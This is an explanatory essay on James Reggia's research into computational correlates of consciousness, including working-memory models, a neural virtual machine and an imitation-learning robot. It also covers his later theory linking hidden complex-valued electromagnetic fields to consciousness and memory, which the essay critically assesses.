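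Finally, Reggia accepts that a correlate is not an explanation, and notes that it might cause consciousness, result from it, or share a common cause with it. His hope rests on a comparison with life. Nineteenth-century vitalists thought that physics and chemistry could never account for living things. Biologists then explained inheritance, metabolism and reproduction one by one, and the mystery faded although they never agreed on a definition of life. Reggia expects the mystery of consciousness to fade too. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the vitalists were largely puzzled by how living things do what they do, while the hard problem is about what remains once science has explained everything the brain does. In *Modeling Working Memory To Identify Computational Correlates of Consciousness*, Reggia, Katz and Davis (2019) concede that, strictly speaking, their results bear only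 on access consciousness, meaning the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling behaviour.

### Candidates from other researchers

By 2017 researchers had proposed many correlates, which Reggia, Huang and Katz sorted into five groups. One group consisted of ways of representing information, such as an attractor, a pattern of activity into which a network settles. Another consisted of properties of the whole system. In one model of this kind, a widespread "global workspace" became active when the model named the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, a task that takes people conscious effort, but not when it simply read the word. The third group covered machines with a model of themselves, including a robot that recognised itself in a mirror. The last two were networks that represent the contents of other networks, and mechanisms of control such as attention.

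Some scientists would go straight from one of these correlates to a conscious machine. According to *AI and Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of the global workspace theory, argued in 2017, with two collaborators, that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Reggia and his co-authors were more cautious, because a correlate must be absent from unconscious processing, and nobody had shown this for any of the candidates. For example, a spinal cord removed from a lamprey is unlikely to be conscious, but it still produces coordinated movements through widespread neural activity.

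### The card-matching model

Reggia's group first built a model of working memory, the short-lived store of information in use during thought, and then asked which mechanisms the model had needed. They chose working memory because psychologists generally regard storing, manipulating and recalling its contents as conscious and reportable. It is also small enough to model, since people can hold only about four separate items in it.

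Sylvester and Reggia (2016), in *Engineering neural systems for high-level problem solving*, tested a system named GALIS on a card game in which pairs of matching cards lie face down on a table. In each round the player turns over two cards, removes them if they match and turns them back if they do not. The aim is to clear the table in as few rounds as possible, so the player must remember which cards they have seen and where.

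GALIS has separate pathways for what a card shows and where it lies. Its working memory is a network that links the two by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. A single exposure stores a pattern and its location as one attractor. If the system later turns over a card with horizontal stripes, the stripes alone make the network settle into the full stored pair, which includes the location of the matching card. Memories decay over time, so older ones disappear.

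A control module determines when all this happens. It contains a second network that stores instructions as attractors, along with their order. The network settles into one instruction, the system carries it out, and that state then becomes unstable and gives way to the next instruction. There are short programs for situations with no cards, one card or two cards face up.

Each instruction opens or closes some of nine gates. A gate is a number that multiplies a signal elsewhere in the system. If a unit in the motor network has output o, the outside world receives g × o, so g = 0 blocks the movement and g = 1 lets it through unchanged. One gate controls pointing at a card. Two determine whether a card's pattern and its location enter working memory, and another switches learning on. Three are used to compare and manipulate what is in memory, one moves visual attention to a new place, and the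 last switches the control module to a different program.

The model cleared the table in every one of hundreds of randomly generated games. Sylvester and Reggia also had 34 people play.

| Cards | Fewest rounds possible | Model, average of 200 runs | People, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 6 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 21.2 | 18.9 |

The model took about 10% more rounds than people with 8 cards, 4% fewer with 12 and 12% more with 16. These results are close, but they are weak evidence that people use the same mechanisms, because the match depended on choosing a suitable rate of decay and Sylvester and Reggia wrote the instructions by hand. They ran a conventional symbolic program as a control, and the neural model performed similarly to both the program and people, so one cannot tell from the number of rounds whether a player's memory works by attractors and gates.

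### Three proposed correlates

From this work Reggia, Katz and Davis drew three candidates:

- **Learned sequences of attractors.** The network passes through a series of stable states, each representing a step of thought or an instruction. Other researchers had proposed single attractors, or any path of activity through a network. Reggia's version requires that the states be learned, that they take part in high-level reasoning, and that the sequence help to control behaviour.
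- **Top-down gating of working memory.** One network controls whether others store, discard, learn or pass on information. Reggia suggests that such control may contribute to the sense of being the author of one's own thoughts.
- **Very fast changes of connection strength.** A person told to add 16 to 17 retains both numbers at once and soon forgets them. The model needs connections that learn from one presentation and can unlearn as quickly.

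A mechanism that a model needs to work does not necessarily accompany consciousness. Working memory may be conscious while much of the machinery that runs it is not, just as people can report a word they have remembered without knowing how they retrieved it. Reggia and his co-authors admitted in 2017 that gating, like the older candidates, might also occur in unconscious processing. All three proposals are best read as hypotheses about where to look for mechanisms that accompany consciousness.

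### A neural network that runs programs

GALIS played cards and did one standard memory test, but it could not build structured thoughts out of simpler ones or deliberately erase an item it no longer needed. Garrett Katz, Gregory Davis, Rodolphe Gentili and Reggia described a general-purpose successor, the neural virtual machine (NVM), in *A programmable neural virtual machine based on a fast store-erase learning rule* (2019). The user writes a program in a simple language, much like the assembly languages of ordinary computers. The NVM turns the program into connection strengths in a set of linked networks, whose activity carries it out. Patterns spread over many units represent the symbols, and gates control the flow between networks. In principle the NVM can compute anything a conventional computer can, but only as the number of neurons grows without bound.

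Its learning rule stores a new association and erases the old one in the same step. A simplified linear network shows how this is possible. Let x be a cue, and let W be the connection strengths that turn it into an old memory y, so that Wx = y. To make the cue produce a new memory z, the network changes its connections by

ΔW = (z − y)xᵀ / (xᵀx)

Multiplying the new connections by x gives y + (z − y), which is z. The z term is Hebbian learning, and the −y term is its reverse, which weakens the old link. Memories linked to cues that do not overlap with x stay the same.

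Katz and colleagues later extended the NVM. Katz, Gupta and Reggia (2020), in *Reinforcement-based Program Induction in a Neural Virtual Machine*, trained it with rewards to learn small programs, such as reversing a list or finding its largest element. Katz, Akshay and colleagues (2021), in *Tunable Neural Encoding of a Symbolic Robotic Manipulation Algorithm*, used it to control a simulated robot that restacks blocks. The group also showed that a neural working memory that combines gating and fast learning could hold branching data structures and support hierarchical planning. This work supports Reggia's view that the mechanisms are powerful enough for complex thought, but it does not address whether they are unique to conscious thought.

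The NVM shows one way to map explicit steps onto a neural network, and its designers understand that mapping because they built it. This doesn't establish that the brain does anything similar, and the example of the fielder and the ball is a reason to doubt that it does.

### Robots that infer intentions

The group wanted to test these ideas on a robot that learns by imitation. Their program CERIL, short for Cause-Effect Reasoning in Imitation Learning, controls a two-armed robot. A person demonstrates a task once in a virtual workspace, for instance replacing a faulty disk drive marked by a red light. CERIL infers the person's goal and makes its own plan to reach it. The robot can therefore still do the task if the faulty drive is in another slot or if it has to pass the new drive from one gripper to the other.

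CERIL's reasoning comes directly from Reggia's theory of diagnosis. In *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating* (2018), Reggia, Katz and Davis call it an extended version of parsimonious covering theory and cite Peng and Reggia's book. Intentions replace disorders, observed actions replace symptoms, and CERIL looks for a simple set of intentions that could have caused all the actions. The extensions supply some of what the diagnostic theory lacked. CERIL takes account of the order of events and of positions in space, and after reasoning back from actions to intentions, it reasons forward to make a plan.

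CERIL worked on tasks with disk drives, pipes and valves, and toy blocks, and it interpreted action sequences from a set of 5,000 simulated emergency plans. But it was a conventional symbolic program. By 2018 the group had replaced the software for the robot's movements with neural networks, which barely changed the robot's behaviour, but the reasoning was still symbolic. Converting the reasoning too was meant to test the three correlates. If the NVM could run CERIL without any new mechanism, that would be evidence for the correlates.

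### The case for artificial conscious intelligence

Reggia then asked what research on consciousness could, in turn, do for AI. In *Artificial Conscious Intelligence* (2020), Reggia, Katz and Davis begin with Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their behaviour. They think this made AI a respectable science but also led most researchers to ignore consciousness. They list ten functions that others had proposed for consciousness, including detecting errors, dealing with novelty and modelling oneself, and observe that nearly all involve processing information. They hypothesise that consciousness serves working memory and its very fast learning, on which the other functions may depend.

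They expected simulated consciousness to improve AI straight away. People switch to conscious reasoning when they face something unfamiliar, such as a crash on the road ahead, whereas the AI systems of the time often failed in new situations. A model of itself might also help a robot understand people's roles and points of view. Instantiated consciousness would matter more to science. Researchers could study a conscious machine far more closely than a person, and might learn to recognise consciousness in animals or better understand disorders such as schizophrenia and dementia.

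The two halves of this case are in tension. Reggia and his co-authors define a function of consciousness as something for which consciousness is largely necessary. If a machine without experience can gain the same robustness from a simulation, then experience is not necessary for that robustness, which weakens the argument that consciousness evolved because it is useful.

### What AI's success has changed

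Some of the evidence behind these papers is now out of date. In 2017 Reggia, Huang and Katz wrote that symbolic programs were much better than neural networks at high-level cognition, and in 2020 Reggia, Katz and Davis wrote that no AI system could consistently pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in typed conversation that it is human. Chatbots have since "aced" the test, according to Scientific American. These chatbots are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. According to Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, they can explain and reason, and advanced versions propose scientific hypotheses, test them in computational experiments and write up the results.

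The new systems also make it harder to treat fast learning as a correlate of consciousness. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) discusses a family of networks with rapidly changing connections that came out of recent work on language modelling. If these networks are unconscious, fast changes alone are not a correlate, and Reggia would need some further feature to distinguish the changes in human working memory.

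It is less clear whether the computational explanatory gap has narrowed. Reggia defined it as a gap in understanding rather than in what neural networks can do, so the chatbots' abilities do not narrow it by themselves. He and his co-authors remarked in 2017 that even when a network has learned a task very well, what it has learned remains largely opaque. The engineers who trained the chatbots did not first work out how reasoning maps onto connection strengths. By contrast, the NVM's designers can say what each instruction does to the network, but the NVM has performed only small tasks. Interpretability research addresses the gap more directly by trying to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can read every connection in a model and repeat any run exactly. An account of how such a model plans or reasons would narrow the gap,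 even if the brain turned out to do it differently.

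## Why does he now look to electromagnetic fields to explain consciousness?

Since 2024 Reggia has published, as sole author, a theory that experience belongs to the brain's electromagnetic fields. This is a different kind of theory from his computational correlates. The new theory began with a question in physics about what would follow if the laws of electricity and magnetism were as symmetrical as possible.

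### The missing magnetic charge

In Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, electric and magnetic fields behave almost alike. A changing magnetic field produces an electric field, and a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. But electric fields also spread out from electric charges, such as electrons and protons, and there is no known magnetic equivalent of charge. Cutting a bar magnet in half gives two smaller magnets, each with a north and a south pole. Many physicists still suspect that isolated poles, called magnetic monopoles, exist, but they have found none in cosmic rays or accelerator experiments.

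Reggia (2024), in *Generalizing Maxwell’s equations to complex-valued electromagnetic fields*, proposed that monopoles are everywhere but that their magnetic fields are hidden. He gives each field a second part, multiplied by i, the square root of −1:

E = Ex + iEt and B = Bx + iBt

Ex and Bx are the familiar electric and magnetic fields, and Et and Bt are new and unobservable. He then adds a term to the two equations that lacked one.

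| Maxwell | Reggia |
|---|---|
| ∇·E = ρ/ε₀ | ∇·E = ρ/ε₀ |
| ∇×E = −∂B/∂t | ∇×E = −icμ₀J − ∂B/∂t |
| ∇·B = 0 | ∇·B = icμ₀ρ |
| ∇×B = μ₀J + (1/c²)∂E/∂t | ∇×B = μ₀J + (1/c²)∂E/∂t |

Here ρ is the density of electric charge, J is the density of electric current, c is the speed of light, and ε₀ and μ₀ are constants. The symbol ∇· measures how much a field spreads out from a point, and ∇× measures how much it circulates around one. Because the added terms use ordinary charge and current, every electron and proton is also a monopole in this theory, and no new kind of particle is needed.

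Each of Reggia's equations amounts to two, one for the real parts and one for the imaginary parts. The third splits into

∇x·Bx = 0 and ∇t·Bt = cμ₀ρ

The left-hand equation is Maxwell's original law, so experiments in ordinary space should still find no monopoles. In the right-hand equation, electric charge is the source of the hidden magnetic field. The other equations split in the same way, and the real half is always Maxwell's, so the theory agrees with every result in classical electromagnetism. This agreement is not evidence for the hidden half, because Reggia guaranteed it by defining ∇· and ∇× so that the two halves never mix.

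### Fields that extend into time

In this first version, the hidden parts lay in an unobservable extra region of space. A few months later, Reggia (2024), in *Maximizing the symmetry of Maxwell's equations*, moved them into time. Since each hidden field has three components, he concludes that time has three dimensions too, and that a clock measures only the distance travelled through them. He finds it puzzling that fields would extend only into space if space and time form a single spacetime. Standard relativity at least partly resolves this, because it already combines the electric and magnetic fields into one object with components in time as well as space.

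The theory keeps a rule that also holds in ordinary relativity:

vx² + vτ² = c²

An object's speed through time is how fast it ages. Light moves through space at c and does not age, while an object at rest in space moves through time at c. Reggia calculates that the hidden part of an electromagnetic wave also moves through time at c. Someone who switches on a lamp and stands still would therefore travel through time with the hidden part of its light.

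Matter slows the ordinary part of a wave, and a conductor soon absorbs it. In *Complex-Valued Electromagnetic Fields in Matter*, Reggia (2025) finds that neither happens to the hidden part. The hidden part weakens only by spreading out, in proportion to 1/r, where r is the distance in time from its source. This result led him to consider the brain, which conducts electricity and constantly produces electromagnetic waves.

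### Consciousness as a field

Other researchers had already attributed consciousness to the brain's ordinary electromagnetic fields. Johnjoe McFadden of the University of Surrey, one of the main proponents, first published his theory in 2002. It addresses the binding problem, which is how a person sees a single scene when the brain processes colour, shape and movement in different places. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) argues that fields are unified by nature, since the field at any point combines contributions from many neurons. These contributions add up when the neurons fire in step and tend to cancel when they don't. He identifies the conscious mind with the combined field, and unconscious processing with the neurons that are insensitive to it.

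The field also has to affect behaviour. McFadden proposes that it triggers neurons already close to firing, for which a change of less than a thousandth of a volt can matter. There is some evidence that fields influence neurons, though a field could do so without being conscious. MIT News' *Brain networks encoding memory come together via electric fields* describes a 2023 study which found that electric fields coordinated networks of neurons holding information in working memory. But Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, who reviewed 21 field theories, note in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* (2025) that synapses, the connections between neurons, have a much larger effect. They also found that no direct test had validated any of the theories' mechanisms.

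Reggia finds the case for field theories compelling. He points out that the brain's electrical rhythms run at 0.5 to 4 cycles a second in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, and mostly at 8 to 100 when a person is conscious. He had already suggested in "Time, Memory, and the Physical Basis of Consciousness" (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2025) that complex-valued fields might help explain consciousness. In *Complex-Valued Electromagnetic Fields in Matter* he argues that hidden fields would improve any of the existing theories, without choosing between them.

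### A wavefront that travels with the brain

A brain at rest moves through time at c, and so do the hidden parts of the waves it produces, so these parts stay with the brain. As the brain produces new waves, their hidden parts join the earlier ones to form what Reggia calls the temporal wavefront. He uses it to explain several features of experience.

One is the length of the experienced present, which psychologists estimate at between a tenth of a second and a couple of seconds. Reggia argues that ordinary fields exist only at an instant, whereas hidden fields extend into time, which would at least partly explain why the present has a duration. But an experience of duration may not need a physical basis that extends through time, because neurons active now can carry information about what happened a moment ago. Closer to Truth's *McComas hippocampal memory stream theory* describes one such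 explanation, in which a short-lived memory trace in the firing of the hippocampus, a brain region essential to memory, gives consciousness its minimum duration.

Reggia also uses the wavefront to explain why time seems to flow. Many physicists think that past, present and future all exist equally and that nothing in physics corresponds to a moving present. In Reggia's theory, however, objects move through time, and the wavefront advances with the brain. This explanation seems to assume what it should explain, because the wavefront doesn't advance if nothing really flows. And if objects do move through time, a stone moves through it just as a brain does, so the movement alone cannot account for a feeling that only the brain has.

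His most ambitious proposal is about episodic memory, the memory of events a person has lived through. He suggests that the wavefront preserves patterns from the brain's earlier fields, and that the cortex can detect and replay them. Remembering would then be a kind of perception, which would explain why people feel they travel back to an event and why recall reactivates areas of the cortex that were active during it. Each recall would strengthen the memory by adding its pattern to the wavefront again, and people would forget partly because the waves weaken.

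He also applies the idea to people whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut, and whose two hemispheres then have different episodic memories. Reggia says this is a problem for earlier field theories, because ordinary fields would still mix across the gap. The hidden waves, he says, do not move through space, so they would stay in the hemisphere that produced them. However, ordinary field effects are short-range, so they might leave the hemispheres separate as well. Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields* describes an experiment on a slice of hippocampus cut in two, in which the effects crossed the gap but faded with distance.

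### How could hidden fields act on neurons?

For the cortex to read the wavefront, hidden fields must change what neurons do. Reggia acknowledges that this is "only a theoretical hypothesis", and his own equations make it a difficult one. In *Maximizing the symmetry of Maxwell’s equations* he extends the standard law for the force on a charge q:

F = q(Ex + vx × Bx) + icq(Bt − (1/c²) vt × Et)

Here vt is the charge's velocity through time as an observer measures it. The ordinary fields appear only in the real part of the force, which acts in space, and the hidden fields only in the imaginary part, which acts in time. He concludes that hidden fields have no direct influence on how a particle moves through space. But a neuron fires when charged atoms move through space across its membrane, and hidden fields cannot push those atoms directly, as McFadden's fields can. The 2025 paper assumes that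 hidden fields affect the brain but gives no mechanism.

Retrieval is a further difficulty. If waves from many moments overlap in the brain, the field at any point is their sum. Three waves with strengths of 2, 3 and −1 give a total of 4, and the three numbers can't be worked out from the total alone. Reggia mentions that interference would blur old memories, but he does not explain how the cortex would pick out one afternoon from decades of accumulated waves. Old waves would also be very weak. By the 1/r rule, a wave from a year ago would be about one thirty-millionth as strong as one from a second ago.

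### Can synapses store a lifetime?

Reggia looks beyond synapses mainly because people can remember a great many events after experiencing each only once. In psychological tests, people have remembered details of thousands of pictures after one brief look at each. Reggia finds it "hardly credible" that one-step changes in synapses could record a lifetime of experiences. He notes that the artificial networks used in AI need many repetitions to learn, and that models that learn in one step, such as his group's neural virtual machine, have limited capacity.

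These comparisons show the limits of particular artificial networks, and the brain may learn differently. On the standard account, the brain can also store a memory in stages. Nautilus' *How We Remember Last Weekend* describes how an experience strengthens connections between particular neurons, after which brief, fast oscillations called ripples may consolidate the memory in the cortex. A single event can therefore keep changing synapses after it ends.

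He also compares episodic memory with working memory. He accepts that fast synaptic changes and continued firing explain working memory, and points out that it holds only a few items. But that limit is on how much a person can keep in use at once, not on how much the brain can store. Reggia distinguishes the two systems and describes episodic memory as depending on the hippocampus and on traces across the cortex, so there is little reason to expect the two to have the same capacity. Unlike Reggia, McFadden argues that the brain's field may be the basis of working memory.

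Reggia doesn't estimate how much information a lifetime of memories contains or how much synapses can hold. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, and an 80-year life has about 1.7 billion waking seconds, so there are roughly 60,000 synapses per waking second. Many synapses serve other functions, as he points out, but people also don't keep a full record of each second. In *Consciousness as a Memory System*, Budson, Richman and Kensinger observe that episodic memory is prone to forgetting and false memories, and would be a terrible system if its only purpose were to represent the past accurately. They think it serves partly to recombine memories for planning.

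Brain damage is stronger evidence against the wavefront. People with damage to the hippocampus often cannot form new episodic memories but keep many old ones. If the brain's fields recorded every experience automatically, these people should have the new memories too, and those should be fresher than the old ones.

Even if the wavefront did store memories, it might not explain experience. In *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, a review that Reggia cites, Jones and Hunt (2023) treat memory and experience as separate problems, because a system such as a video camera could in theory store memories without feeling anything. They leave open the possibility that the two problems may turn out to be one.

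### Tests and responses

Reggia says there is no experimental evidence for or against hidden fields, and he calls their application to consciousness speculative. In *Maximizing the symmetry of Maxwell's equations* he sketches two possible tests, neither of which involves the brain.

One experiment uses radioactive particles with a positive charge, fixed in a thin hollow sphere. The experimenter adds a much larger negative charge and then removes it. If the theory is right, the hidden magnetic field left behind should slow the particles' movement through time, so they should decay more slowly than particles in an identical sphere that never received the added charge. But this prediction is hard to reconcile with his rule that anything at rest in space moves through time at the full speed c.

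The other test uses a flash of light at the centre of a glass sphere. Ordinary light escapes almost at once. Reggia calculated that the glass would slow the hidden part to c/n, where n is the refractive index, about 1.5. Under the speed rule, this light would have to make up the difference by moving through space, so a faint glow should leak out for longer than Maxwell's equations predict.

His 2025 paper undermines this second test, because in it the hidden part does not slow down in matter, so there is no reason to expect it to leak. The papers differ in one mathematical step. In 2024 Reggia kept c in the term that measures change across hidden time, but in 2025 he replaces it with c/n there, as he does throughout the equations. His account of memory depends on the 2025 version, because hidden waves that slowed down in matter would fall behind the brain instead of accumulating in it.

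In the abstract of a 2025 talk to the American Physical Society, *Complex-Valued Electromagnetic Fields Suggest that Time is Three Dimensional*, Reggia wrote of a "critical need" for experiments. He thinks the existence of hidden fields would have substantial implications for how to create an artificial consciousness and for whether some animals are conscious, but he does not say what they would be. Neither physicists nor consciousness researchers appear to have published a response to the theory.
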